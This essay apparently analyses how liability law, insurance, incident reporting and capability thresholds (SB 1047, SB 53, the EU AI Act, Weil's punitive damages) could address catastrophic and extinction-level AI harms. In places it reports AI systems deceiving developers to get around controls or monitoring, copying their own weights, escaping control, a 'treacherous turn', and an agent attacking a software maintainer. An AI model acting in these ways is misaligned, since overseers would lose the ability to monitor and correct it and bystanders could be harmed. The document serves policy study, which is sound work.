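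Human extinction would leave the insurer judgment proof too. Insurers set premiums according to the claims they expect to pay, and they would never pay a claim for extinction, so in a competitive market that risk would add nothing to the premium. The premium would still reflect smaller accidents, and precautions against those might also reduce the risk of extinction.

Shavell also considers a tax equal to the expected harm, which a company would pay before any accident. This works when a large harm is unlikely. A firm with $100,000 could not pay for $1 million of pollution damage, but it could pay $10,000 for a 1 per cent chance of causing it. The AI developer could not pay the tax, because its expected harm of $800 trillion is 1,600 times its assets. It could afford the tax only if the risk of extinction were below about one in 160,000, and above that level the tax would amount to a ban.

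A government could in principle collect such a tax, since everyone would still be alive, but it would first have to estimate the risk. Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, notes that an advantage of liability is that the state doesn't need to make this estimate. The tax lacks that advantage, though it doesn't depend on courts surviving the harm. The officials setting it would need much the same information as officials deciding whether to license the model.

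### The nuclear model

The nuclear industry faced a milder version of this problem in the 1950s. Companies hesitated to build reactors because one accident could ruin them, and insurers would not cover the full risk. In the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, Congress required operators to buy about $60 million of private insurance, promised another $500 million from the government, and capped liability at the total. It later replaced most of the government's money with an industry pool. If the damages from an accident exceed the plant's own insurance, now $500 million, every reactor operator in the country must contribute up to a fixed amount. In 2024 the plant's insurance and the pool together came to more than $16 billion.

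This arrangement has worked for survivable accidents. After Three Mile Island, the insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The pool also gives each operator a financial reason to care about safety at other companies' plants. At $10 million a life, however, $16 billion would cover only 1,600 deaths, and the cap leaves an operator with no financial reason to prevent harm beyond that amount. The cap was a deliberate compromise. Congress wanted companies to build reactors, and the government relied on licensing as well as liability to make them safe.

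In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), Ha-Chi Tran of the London School of Economics examines whether a similar system could compensate people for AI harms that cross borders. She thinks research on AI governance has concentrated too much on prevention. No test can foresee every harm that appears once people use a system, and victims in poorer countries may have no court or insurer that can help them. She looks for designs that could be transferred to AI, including strict liability, shared compensation funds, and rules that "channel" all claims to a single responsible party.

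The international system of nuclear liability would be difficult to transfer to AI. The Paris Convention, a 1960 treaty with mostly European members, directs claims to the operator of the reactor. It now provides at least €700 million from private insurance, another €500 million from the state concerned and €300 million from other member states. But an AI system may combine one company's model with another's software in a third company's product, and Tran doubts anyone could fairly choose one of them to bear all the liability. A start-up in a poor country might be the easiest to identify and the least able to pay. Governments would also have to agree on what counts as an AI incident during a technological race between the United States and China. If they covered the largest losses with public money, developers might keep the profits while taxpayers bore the risk.

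Tran therefore doesn't propose a particular institution. Her case for preparing compensation in advance is persuasive for harms that leave victims to compensate, but even the three layers of the Paris system wouldn't help if no one were left to receive the money.

### Weil's charge for risks that did not materialise

Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes a way to use liability against extinction in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. He accepts that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes where compensation would be impossible. When an AI system causes a smaller harm, he would have the court also charge the developer for the much larger harm the system risked. The court would do this through punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss and normally punish especially bad conduct.

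The aim, as he explains in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, is for developers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause. In simplified form, the punitive damages would be

expected uninsurable harm ÷ probability of a survivable case.

Suppose a model has a one in ten million chance of killing everyone. If each life is valued at $10 million, the expected loss is $8 billion. Suppose the model also has a 10 per cent chance of escaping its operators in a way that causes $100 million of damage and reveals the same underlying fault. If that happened, the court would award the victims $100 million and add $80 billion in punitive damages. Before the accident, the developer would have a 10 per cent chance of paying the $80 billion, so its expected payment for the risk of extinction would be $8 billion.

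This improves on ordinary liability because the court, the victims and the developer all still exist. But when the risk is large, the damages again exceed the developer's assets. For a 1 per cent chance of extinction, the same formula would give punitive damages of $8 quadrillion. A developer with $500 billion in assets and a 10 per cent chance of a survivable accident could pay in full only if the extinction risk were below about one in 1.6 million. If the risk were higher, it would still expect to lose up to $50 billion, ten times the most it could expect to lose under ordinary liability in the earlier example.

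American courts might not award such sums. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation would rarely be constitutional, and here they would be 800 times as large. A court would also need an estimate of the extinction risk, so Weil's proposal loses some of liability's informational advantage. But the court would have a real failure to study, which a licensing authority might not.

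The harder objection is that a survivable failure may never happen. Weil says in an article for the Institute for Law & AI that liability works poorly for uninsurable harms if warning shots are unlikely. A warning shot is a survivable failure that reveals a larger danger and might move governments to act. If an AI system behaved well until it was powerful enough to escape control, courts would have no earlier case in which to award damages for the risk.

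Developers might also stop a model from making the small, visible mistakes that lead to lawsuits without fixing the underlying fault. Weil acknowledges this problem in an online comment. He would allow the extra damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways to prevent the smaller harm would also have reduced the uninsurable risk. That would help direct the penalty at the right faults, but the court would have to know how the two harms are connected.

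By February 2026 Weil was combining punitive damages with strict liability and an insurance requirement that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College's (2026) announcement of a talk he was to give there. The insurance requirement is a pre-harm trigger, since a developer would have to buy cover based on what its model could do. Someone would therefore have to test the model before it caused any harm.

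### Whether tort law should come second

van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, published by Lawfare, reached a more modest view of liability. They called tort law's role "important, albeit subsidiary", and said that if forced to choose between it and regulation, governments should probably choose regulation. Tort law could fill the gap until regulation existed and support it afterwards.

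Some writers see advantages in liability. American tort law already requires AI developers to take reasonable care, so no new statute is needed for that duty to apply. Courts can adapt the law to a technology case by case, and a company may find it harder to influence many courts than one regulator. Liability can also encourage a developer to do more than the rules require.

Liability cannot encourage a company to take proper care against harms that would cost more than the company is worth. Judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider full liability unfair, and cases can take years or decades. A company might also avoid investigating its own models for fear that the records would help someone sue it for negligence. This would be especially damaging if an investigation would have given the only warning of a terminal harm.

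van der Merwe and colleagues also describe a selection effect. If several companies assess the same danger, the one that most underestimates it will expect the lowest liability and may release its model first. Higher damages don't solve this, because a company that wrongly believes its risk is zero expects to pay nothing however large the damages are. A rule that requires every developer to take certain precautions applies to the overconfident company as well.

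Weil replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (August 2024), arguing that liability's key advantage is that it directly addresses the core problem of frontier AI, the risks developers create for other people. A regulator has to know which precautions work, while a developer facing the full cost of an accident has a reason to find out. The argument is strong for harms a company can pay for. For terminal harms, it depends on whether the punitive damages would work, and Weil's own reservations about warning shots make it hard to rely on those damages alone.

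### California's SB 1047

These disagreements became a public argument in 2024, after Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February. The bill covered AI models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a "critical harm".

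The bill defined critical harm as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The definition also covered harm on that scale caused by a model acting with limited human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime, and other harms of comparable severity. Society would survive most of these harms, and a large developer could pay for some of them.

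The main dispute was about what the state could do before any harm happened. The bill originally allowed California's Attorney General to sue a developer for breaking its duties even if nobody had been hurt. A court could impose a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, and up to 30 per cent for a later violation.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote to the state Assembly in July, offering to support the bill if legislators amended it and asking them to narrow what it called pre-harm enforcement. It argued that this approach might suit a mature industry, but that researchers were still working out how to make AI safe, so the state could easily require the wrong precautions. Anthropic preferred to let companies write their own safety plans and hold them responsible if a catastrophe followed. The quality of a company's plan would then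 help a court decide whether it had taken reasonable care.

Anthropic accepted enforcement before any harm occurred against companies that failed to produce or follow a safety plan or lied about it, and against imminent catastrophic risks. Its general argument for waiting resembles Shavell's, because it relies on developers knowing more than officials and having a reason to use that knowledge. That argument works for a cyberattack that does $500 million of damage, but if an accident killed everyone, the developer would never have to defend its safety plan in court. The exception for imminent risks would help only if someone outside the company recognised the danger in time.

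Legislators accepted much of this in August. Under the amended bill, the Attorney General could seek these penalties only if a violation had caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Before any harm occurred, the state could still ask a court to order a developer to comply. The amendments also removed a proposed new state agency for frontier models and made the quality of a developer's safety plan a factor in whether it had taken reasonable care. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, although he was not certain.

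Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message he agreed with the senator that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", but he objected to the bill's threshold. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous, and that the bill took no account of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. The veto therefore did not settle when a state should be able to penalise a developer, and California's legislators returned to the subject the following year with SB 53.

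## What triggers duties in current AI rules

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first US law on frontier AI safety, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Large developers must publish safety plans whether or not anything has gone wrong, but in most cases developers must report an incident only after it has hurt someone. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, divides its duties in a similar way.

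### Incident reports in California

SB 53 applies to developers of models that take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, the same figure as in SB 1047. They have 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, lists four kinds of incident:

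- Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

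Weights are the numbers that a developer adjusts during training and that determine how the model responds. Anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

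Only the deception clause can apply without any harm. If thieves copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would have to report the theft only once somebody died or was injured as a result, which could happen in another country without the developer ever hearing about it. The law also requires developers to alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the event must already meet the definition of a critical safety incident, so this rule wouldn't cover a theft that had not yet hurt anyone.

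The loss-of-control part of the definition has the same gap. A model that copied itself onto outside computers and kept running there would not meet that part until it injured someone. If the loss of control were irreversible, the report would be due when nobody could act on it. This is odd, because the legislature's introduction to the law describes incident reports as a way to inform the authorities about "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety".

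The deception clause is narrow. It covers only deception that happens outside a test designed to provoke it and that shows a catastrophe has become materially more likely. The developer also has to notice the deception, so a model that deceived its developer successfully would not trigger the clause. The clause could still give a useful early warning if models try to deceive people clumsily before they learn to do it well. Weil's punitive damages similarly depend on a fault appearing in a small way first.

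### What California requires before harm

The law's other duties arise from developing and releasing a model. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it protects its models' weights and how it uses outside assessors. The company must publish summaries of its risk assessments before or when it releases a new model. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. This duty is valuable because a model could escape, or help to build a more dangerous successor, before any customer has used it.

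The state does not choose the thresholds or approve the models, though. If a company breaks its own framework, the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue. SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty at least ten times as large for a first violation, but its final version allowed this only after harm or an imminent threat.

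Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law gives the state no systematic way to check compliance. The advocacy group expects enforcement to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The law does protect employees who report violations, and it forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a whistleblower's evidence could lead to a penalty. But the public then has to rely on someone inside the company to notice a problem and report it.

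New York chose an earlier trigger and then largely gave it up. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, would have required developers to report the theft or escape of a model's weights if the incident gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been injured. It would also have forbidden them to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban on release and brought the act close to SB 53. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

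### Serious incidents in the European Union

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a "serious incident" under the AI Act as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. All of these results require harm except a breach of fundamental rights, which need not involve any injury or damage. For example, it could be a serious incident if an employer's software unlawfully discriminated against job applicants.

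The European Commission's *Article 73* places the duty to report on companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. They normally have up to 15 days after they learn of an incident, or ten days if someone has died and two if it has disrupted critical infrastructure. Companies must report if there is a reasonable likelihood that their system caused the incident, but only after the harm has occurred.

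It is also hard to tell what qualifies, because many terms in the definition are undefined or vague, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out. The Act required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025, but it published only a draft that September. In the draft, the European Commission (2025) left out incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models.

Article 73 has little to apply to for now, because in July 2026 the EU postponed the rules that determine which AI systems are high-risk. The amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moves their start to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

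The most capable models have their own rules, which are triggered much earlier. A general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" under the Act if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Regulators can't easily measure this, so the European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold or learning that it will, which can happen while the model is still in training. The company can contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities do not create a systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

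This puts the burden of proof on the company, as nuclear licensing does, but the company doesn't need permission to train or sell the model. It has to test the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, and protect the weights from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, whether or not an accident has happened. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that neglect them.

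These companies must also report serious incidents. Under the Act's definition, most reports would again be due only after harm has occurred, but a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, goes further. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Under the code, such breaches include the theft of a model's weights and a model copying its own weights outside the company's control. A signatory may therefore have to report a theft to the EU's AI Office even when California's rules don't require a report.

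### A stress test on ten incidents

Reporting rules like these are new, and there is little evidence about which incidents they would catch. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) wrote their own rules for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and tested them on ten publicly documented cases. They then used what they learned to look for weaknesses in SB 53 and the AI Act.

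An assessor using their framework works through eight criteria in order:

1. Was AI a cause of the incident, and how confident can the assessor be?
2. Does an existing exclusion apply, for example for military uses?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal a model's weights, or did a developer lose control? If so, the incident goes straight to an international response without any proof of harm.
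4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, the assessor treats them as a group.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic") on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require countries to work together?
7. Did it do permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

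The assessor then escalates the incident, issues an alert so that other countries can prepare or share information, or discards it. An incident that does not meet the third criterion can still be escalated if the harm is severe and crosses borders. These were the results:

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage in several countries | Escalate |
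| Users of the Grok chatbot made sexualised fake images of real people, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour | Escalate |
| About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence funded fake news that its contractors mass-produced with AI | Escalate |
| A Russian network of more than 280 websites planted propaganda for AI models to learn from | Escalate |
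| Security researchers broke into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes | Alert |
| An AI coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution | Alert |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |

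The ricin case shows how a trigger that doesn't require harm can still be late if it requires proof of something else first. Help with a chemical or biological weapon is on the list for immediate escalation, but the assessors never reached that list because the case failed the first criterion. Nobody had confirmed that the accused had used AI, and the accused already knew some toxicology. In a real emergency, investigators might need weeks to find out what a suspect had asked a chatbot. Escalation could instead require only suspicion, but then every poisoning plot by someone with access to a chatbot might qualify.

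The results also depend heavily on judgement. Gomez and colleagues report that the Grok and ChatGPT cases passed the severity test once the assessors grouped many small harms together, but that neither case reached level 4 in any single category under the scale's numerical descriptions. Both scored level 3 in several categories, and the framework has no rule for adding these up. The coding agent case received only an alert, although loss of developer control is meant to bring immediate escalation. Nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model behind it.

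### The case for reporting before harm

Gomez and colleagues' main criticism of both laws is that they usually require confirmed harm. For SB 53, they quote a definition from the whistleblower provisions, under which a theft of model weights counts if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The definition that governs developers' reports leaves out property damage, so the problem is slightly worse than they suggest.

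Different people see different parts of an incident. A developer may discover that someone has stolen its model's weights, but it can't see what the thieves do with them. A hospital or police force may see the victims without knowing that a stolen model was involved. By the time someone connects the theft to the victims, it may be too late to prevent severe and irreversible harm, as Gomez and Machado warn in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*

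Gomez and colleagues propose escalation before harm occurs when three conditions hold together: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is highly probable without action, and nobody can see both the events that create the danger and the resulting harm.

These conditions suit the theft of a dangerous model but are less suited to terminal harm. A 1 per cent chance of human extinction is a very good reason to report, even though the probability is not high. A developer losing control of a model inside its own data centre might also see both the danger and its results, at least at first. If the conditions became law as they stand, that developer could argue that it had no duty to report. It would make more sense to lower the required probability as the possible harm grows, and to treat divided information as an additional reason to report early.

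The study finds other weaknesses. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by what one incident could do, so a million small harms with the same cause might never reach the threshold. Some thresholds are also hard to apply. To tell whether it had met the AI Act's threshold of a breach of fundamental rights, for example, a developer would first have to work out what each relevant law required and how a breach would appear in its data. California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion are clear, but they exclude smaller incidents that are still serious.

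Financial regulators have dealt with some of these problems. The EU's rules on digital failures in finance make firms combine incidents that have the same root cause, and use several moderate thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients or an interruption of more than 24 hours. For ongoing harm, Gomez and colleagues borrow a practice from banks, which expect to lose some money to fraud every month and raise the alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. AI companies could report a sharp rise in the share of users who show signs of psychosis, instead of treating either every case or no case as an incident.

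This idea could also help detect a gradual loss of control. A company might track how often staff overrule its AI agents, or how much of its computing runs without human review, and report when the figure moves outside its normal range. But people would have to agree on definitions and collect enough data to know what is normal. If the technology changes every few months, that may be difficult, and a slow, dangerous drift could become part of the baseline.

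A desk exercise on ten cases can show that a rule has gaps, because one clear failure is enough, but it can't show how often the rule works. Even if the ten cases had been a random sample and the framework had given the right answer in all of them, its true success rate could still be as low as 74 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. Gomez and colleagues instead chose cases to cover different kinds of risk. All ten had already become public, so the exercise doesn't test how the framework handles incidents that nobody detects.

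The team that designed the framework also applied it, and had no independent list of right answers to compare with the results. The researchers acknowledge that other assessors might have judged the cases differently, and they suggest that governments and companies try the rules together in simulated emergencies. Such exercises would also test whether officials can decide in time, which a review of past cases cannot. None of the ten incidents threatened anything like a terminal harm, so the list for immediate escalation was largely untested in the situations where it would matter most.

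### Diseases that governments must always report

The idea of immediate escalation comes from public health. Under the International Health Regulations, which the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted in 2005, a government must notify the WHO of even a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio from a wild virus, or human influenza of a new subtype within 24 hours of assessing it. Governments must also notify the WHO of any other outbreak that meets at least two of four criteria: its effects are serious, it is unusual, it could spread abroad, or other countries might restrict travel or trade.

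One case of smallpox already harms the patient, so this isn't a pure pre-harm trigger. But the duty doesn't depend on how ill the patient is or how many others have caught the disease. The rule is meant to prevent an epidemic, and for that purpose it takes effect very early. A false alarm also does little damage. If a laboratory makes a mistake, a government has sent an unnecessary message, whereas a false alarm under a rule that closed borders or banned a product would do far more damage.

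An equivalent for AI would require developers to report any theft of a frontier model's weights, even without evidence of misuse. This seems to be the easiest improvement to current American laws, because a theft is a fairly definite event and a confidential report would cost little compared with training the model.

Loss of control would be harder to put on the list. Doctors can test for smallpox, and they know what it does from centuries of epidemics. SARS was added after it killed nearly 800 people in 2002 and 2003. So although the list applies before any new harm occurs, it is based on past harms that people survived. There is no comparable history of AI systems escaping control, and developers could reasonably disagree about whether an agent that ignored an instruction for an hour had escaped control.

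Governments also have reasons to hide outbreaks, since other countries may stop buying their goods. China was slow to report SARS. The 2005 regulations partly address this by letting the WHO act on information from other sources and ask the government concerned to verify it. A developer whose weights have been stolen has similar reasons to stay silent, including its share price and the fear of lawsuits. California lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, but the Office of Emergency Services has to review only developers' reports and can choose whether to review those from the public.

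### How a test result becomes a duty

All of these laws leave companies to decide how capable a model has to be before it needs stronger safeguards. Most leading developers use capability thresholds to decide this. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defines a capability threshold as a dangerous ability combined with the safeguards that would make it acceptable, and a "red line" as an ability that would be unacceptable whatever the safeguards.

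The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, for each of several kinds of danger. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

OpenAI's staff test each new model for these abilities. An internal group of safety advisers reviews the results and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who decide. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing a model that reaches High. For a model that reaches Critical, it must also have them during development, because a model that dangerous could do damage before release. The framework said development should halt until OpenAI had worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

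On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it designated Astra as its first Critical model. Two days later it began releasing a version to selected customers that refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks. Only a small group of testers was to have access to the model's full cyber abilities.

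The threshold therefore had consequences before any outsider used Astra in an attack. But OpenAI still released the model after it reached the highest level, having concluded that its safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI had itself defined the level, run the tests and designed the safeguards, and it stood to earn money from the release. It is difficult to say how much of its caution came from the threshold, because the designation came about seven weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test.

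The phrase "cannot rule out" matters because tests can rarely show that a model lacks an ability, since a better prompt or better tools might bring it out. A company that waits for proof could deploy a dangerous model in the meantime. Anthropic had faced this problem in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. It applied stronger protections against help with biological and similar weapons because it could not rule out the need for them, although it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold. Acting on doubt makes a capability trigger apply much earlier. It also gives a company more reason to develop tests good enough to remove the doubt.

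### Thresholds that go out of date

A threshold fixed in computing operations is easier to apply, because a company knows how much computing power it has used and can calculate the amount in advance. But as computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are well behind the frontier. When EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10²⁵ operations in December 2023, only a few models had reached it. By June 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute, had counted more than 30.

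A threshold based on training compute also misses more dangerous models. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. If the amount they needed halved every year, they could match a 10²⁶-operation model with only 10²⁵ operations after about three years and four months, so a model as capable as those California regulates today would fall far below the state's threshold. A model can also become more capable by spending longer on each problem after training, which the training total doesn't measure. SB 53 does count any computing the developer later uses to refine the model.

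Newsom made a version of this objection when he vetoed SB 1047, but he later signed SB 53, which has the same 10²⁶ threshold. In SB 53, the legislature accepts that smaller models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that it may then need to pass another law.

European officials can respond faster. The AI Act requires the Commission to change the computing threshold when necessary to keep up with the technology. A change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. In California, the Department of Technology must review the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It can only recommend changes to the legislature, and its review does not cover the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion.

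The department must also consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law applies to it, and whether outsiders can verify this. These requirements are sensible, but they favour computing power as a trigger over capability, which is more directly related to the danger but harder to check.

Schuett and colleagues asked 166 experts about thresholds for AI models in autumn 2024. Most agreed that computing power alone should not determine whether a model is too dangerous, but they disagreed about what role it should have. They generally thought that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and they worried that companies might underestimate risks to stay below a threshold. They agreed that a company should disclose when a model crosses a threshold, but not on what else the company should have to do.

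Only 116 of the 379 people invited finished the survey. They were not asked directly whether thresholds were a good way to govern AI at all, but some doubted it.

### When a company changes its own rule

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to make them safe. This promise required a severe step before any harm had occurred. A new version without that promise took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic no longer commits to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors, and it has replaced the old system with published safety plans and regular reports on risk.

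Anthropic reasonably argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. A pause by one company removes only that company's share of the danger and may also remove its safety research from the frontier.

Under the new condition, a company will pause only if it has a clear lead, however dangerous its model is. Suppose three companies are equally advanced and all of them think the next model is too dangerous to train. None has a clear lead, so none pauses. A close race is also when companies have the least time for testing, so the promise to pause stops applying when the public would most want it. Only a rule that bound all three would solve this, and no single company can make one.

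SB 53, which had come into force eight weeks earlier, does not prevent such a change. A large developer must follow its published framework, but it may rewrite it. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer that found one of its thresholds too expensive could therefore raise it and explain why, and the Attorney General could not use SB 53 to make it keep the old one.

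## Near misses and smaller failures as warnings

Because a company can rewrite its own thresholds, many people who work on AI policy hope that some event will push governments to set them. They expect a warning shot to come before any disaster that allows no recovery, and they expect legislators to learn from it in time to act, as engineers did from the Comet crashes. Legislators might learn the same lesson from a near miss, with almost no harm done.

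For this to work, five things have to happen:

1. A survivable failure comes before the terminal one.
2. Somebody notices it.
3. Whoever notices it tells people outside the company.
4. Those people take it as a sign of a larger danger.
5. Governments impose binding rules before the larger failure arrives.

If each step had an 80 per cent chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, a warning would get through all five only 33 per cent of the time. With three independent warnings, at least one would get through 70 per cent of the time. Real warnings probably aren't independent, though, because a company that overlooks one escape is likely to overlook the next for the same reason.

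### Whether small failures come first

The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who later led safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute, argued in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI system, somebody will probably build one that is slightly worse. If he is right, milder failures should come before catastrophic ones, which is the main reason for optimism.

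OpenAI has used an argument similar to Wildavsky's for releasing its models widely. Its leaders want society to build "resilience", the ability to withstand and recover from AI disasters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). They compare AI to cars, which became safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws while people kept driving.

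Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think early failures are possible but doubt they would teach enough. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they divide AI development into the time before a system could overpower its makers and the time after. Engineers can study and correct as many systems as they like in the first period, but their methods must then work on the first system of the second, which will have options no earlier system had. They compare this to space probes, which engineers can test for years on the ground but can't retrieve after launch.

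Christiano had answered an earlier version of this argument in a 2022 essay about his disagreements with Yudkowsky. He agreed that people must get the first critical attempt right, but argued that they can learn from experiments and failures before it, and he expected ordinary research to teach them a great deal. He worried about institutions, because nothing forces a company to solve the problem before it builds the dangerous system, and it might see the small failures and carry on.

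A useful warning is much more likely if years, rather than months, pass before any system can overpower its makers. Suppose that visible but survivable accidents happen at random, twice a year on average. Over three years, there is a 99.8 per cent chance of at least one. Over three months, the chance is only 39 per cent, and legislators would have almost no time to respond.

The rate of near misses and smaller failures might also fall just when a warning was most needed, if AI systems behaved well until people could no longer correct them. Bostrom called this a "treacherous turn" in *Superintelligence* (2014). A system might give people a warning by acting too early, but they would be relying on its mistake.

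The incidents of 2026 support Christiano's view that small failures come first, since AI agents escaped their developers' control many times without causing a catastrophe that allowed no recovery. But we can't tell from them whether a safeguard that contains those agents would also contain a far more capable system.

There may also never be a single failure that reveals the danger. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their future without any AI system rebelling. Governments have some reason to look after citizens because they need them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. Companies need employees and customers. If AI systems did most of this work more cheaply, these reasons would weaken, and each loss of influence could make the next harder to resist. For example, companies that no longer needed many workers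 could use their wealth to shape the laws that protect workers.

This outcome is far from certain, because people might still vote, own property and use AI to defend their interests. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right, anyone waiting for a warning shot might not get one, because every step could look like an ordinary business decision. A government would have to watch trends, such as workers' share of income, and decide in advance how far they could move before it stepped in.

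### How aviation collects near misses

When a failure happens, somebody has to notice it and pass the news on. Airlines learned this late. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

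The Federal Aviation Administration set up a national reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began collecting the reports instead. Its staff remove identifying details, look for hazards and alert the people who can fix them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can normally avoid a penalty, unless it involved a crime or an accident. NASA has received more than two million reports.

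These reports can't show how often a particular mistake happens, because people choose whether to send them. Nobody can say how many crashes the programme has prevented either. But the programme gives investigators many failures to study without waiting for anyone to die.

An AI version could protect both employees and companies. Employees might report a model's escape if they knew their employer couldn't dismiss them for doing so. Companies might report more if a prompt and honest report reduced the penalty. Reducing penalties would weaken liability as a deterrent, so it would make sense to copy aviation's exception for accidents. A developer could then report a harmless escape without fear, but it would still be liable if its model attacked another company.

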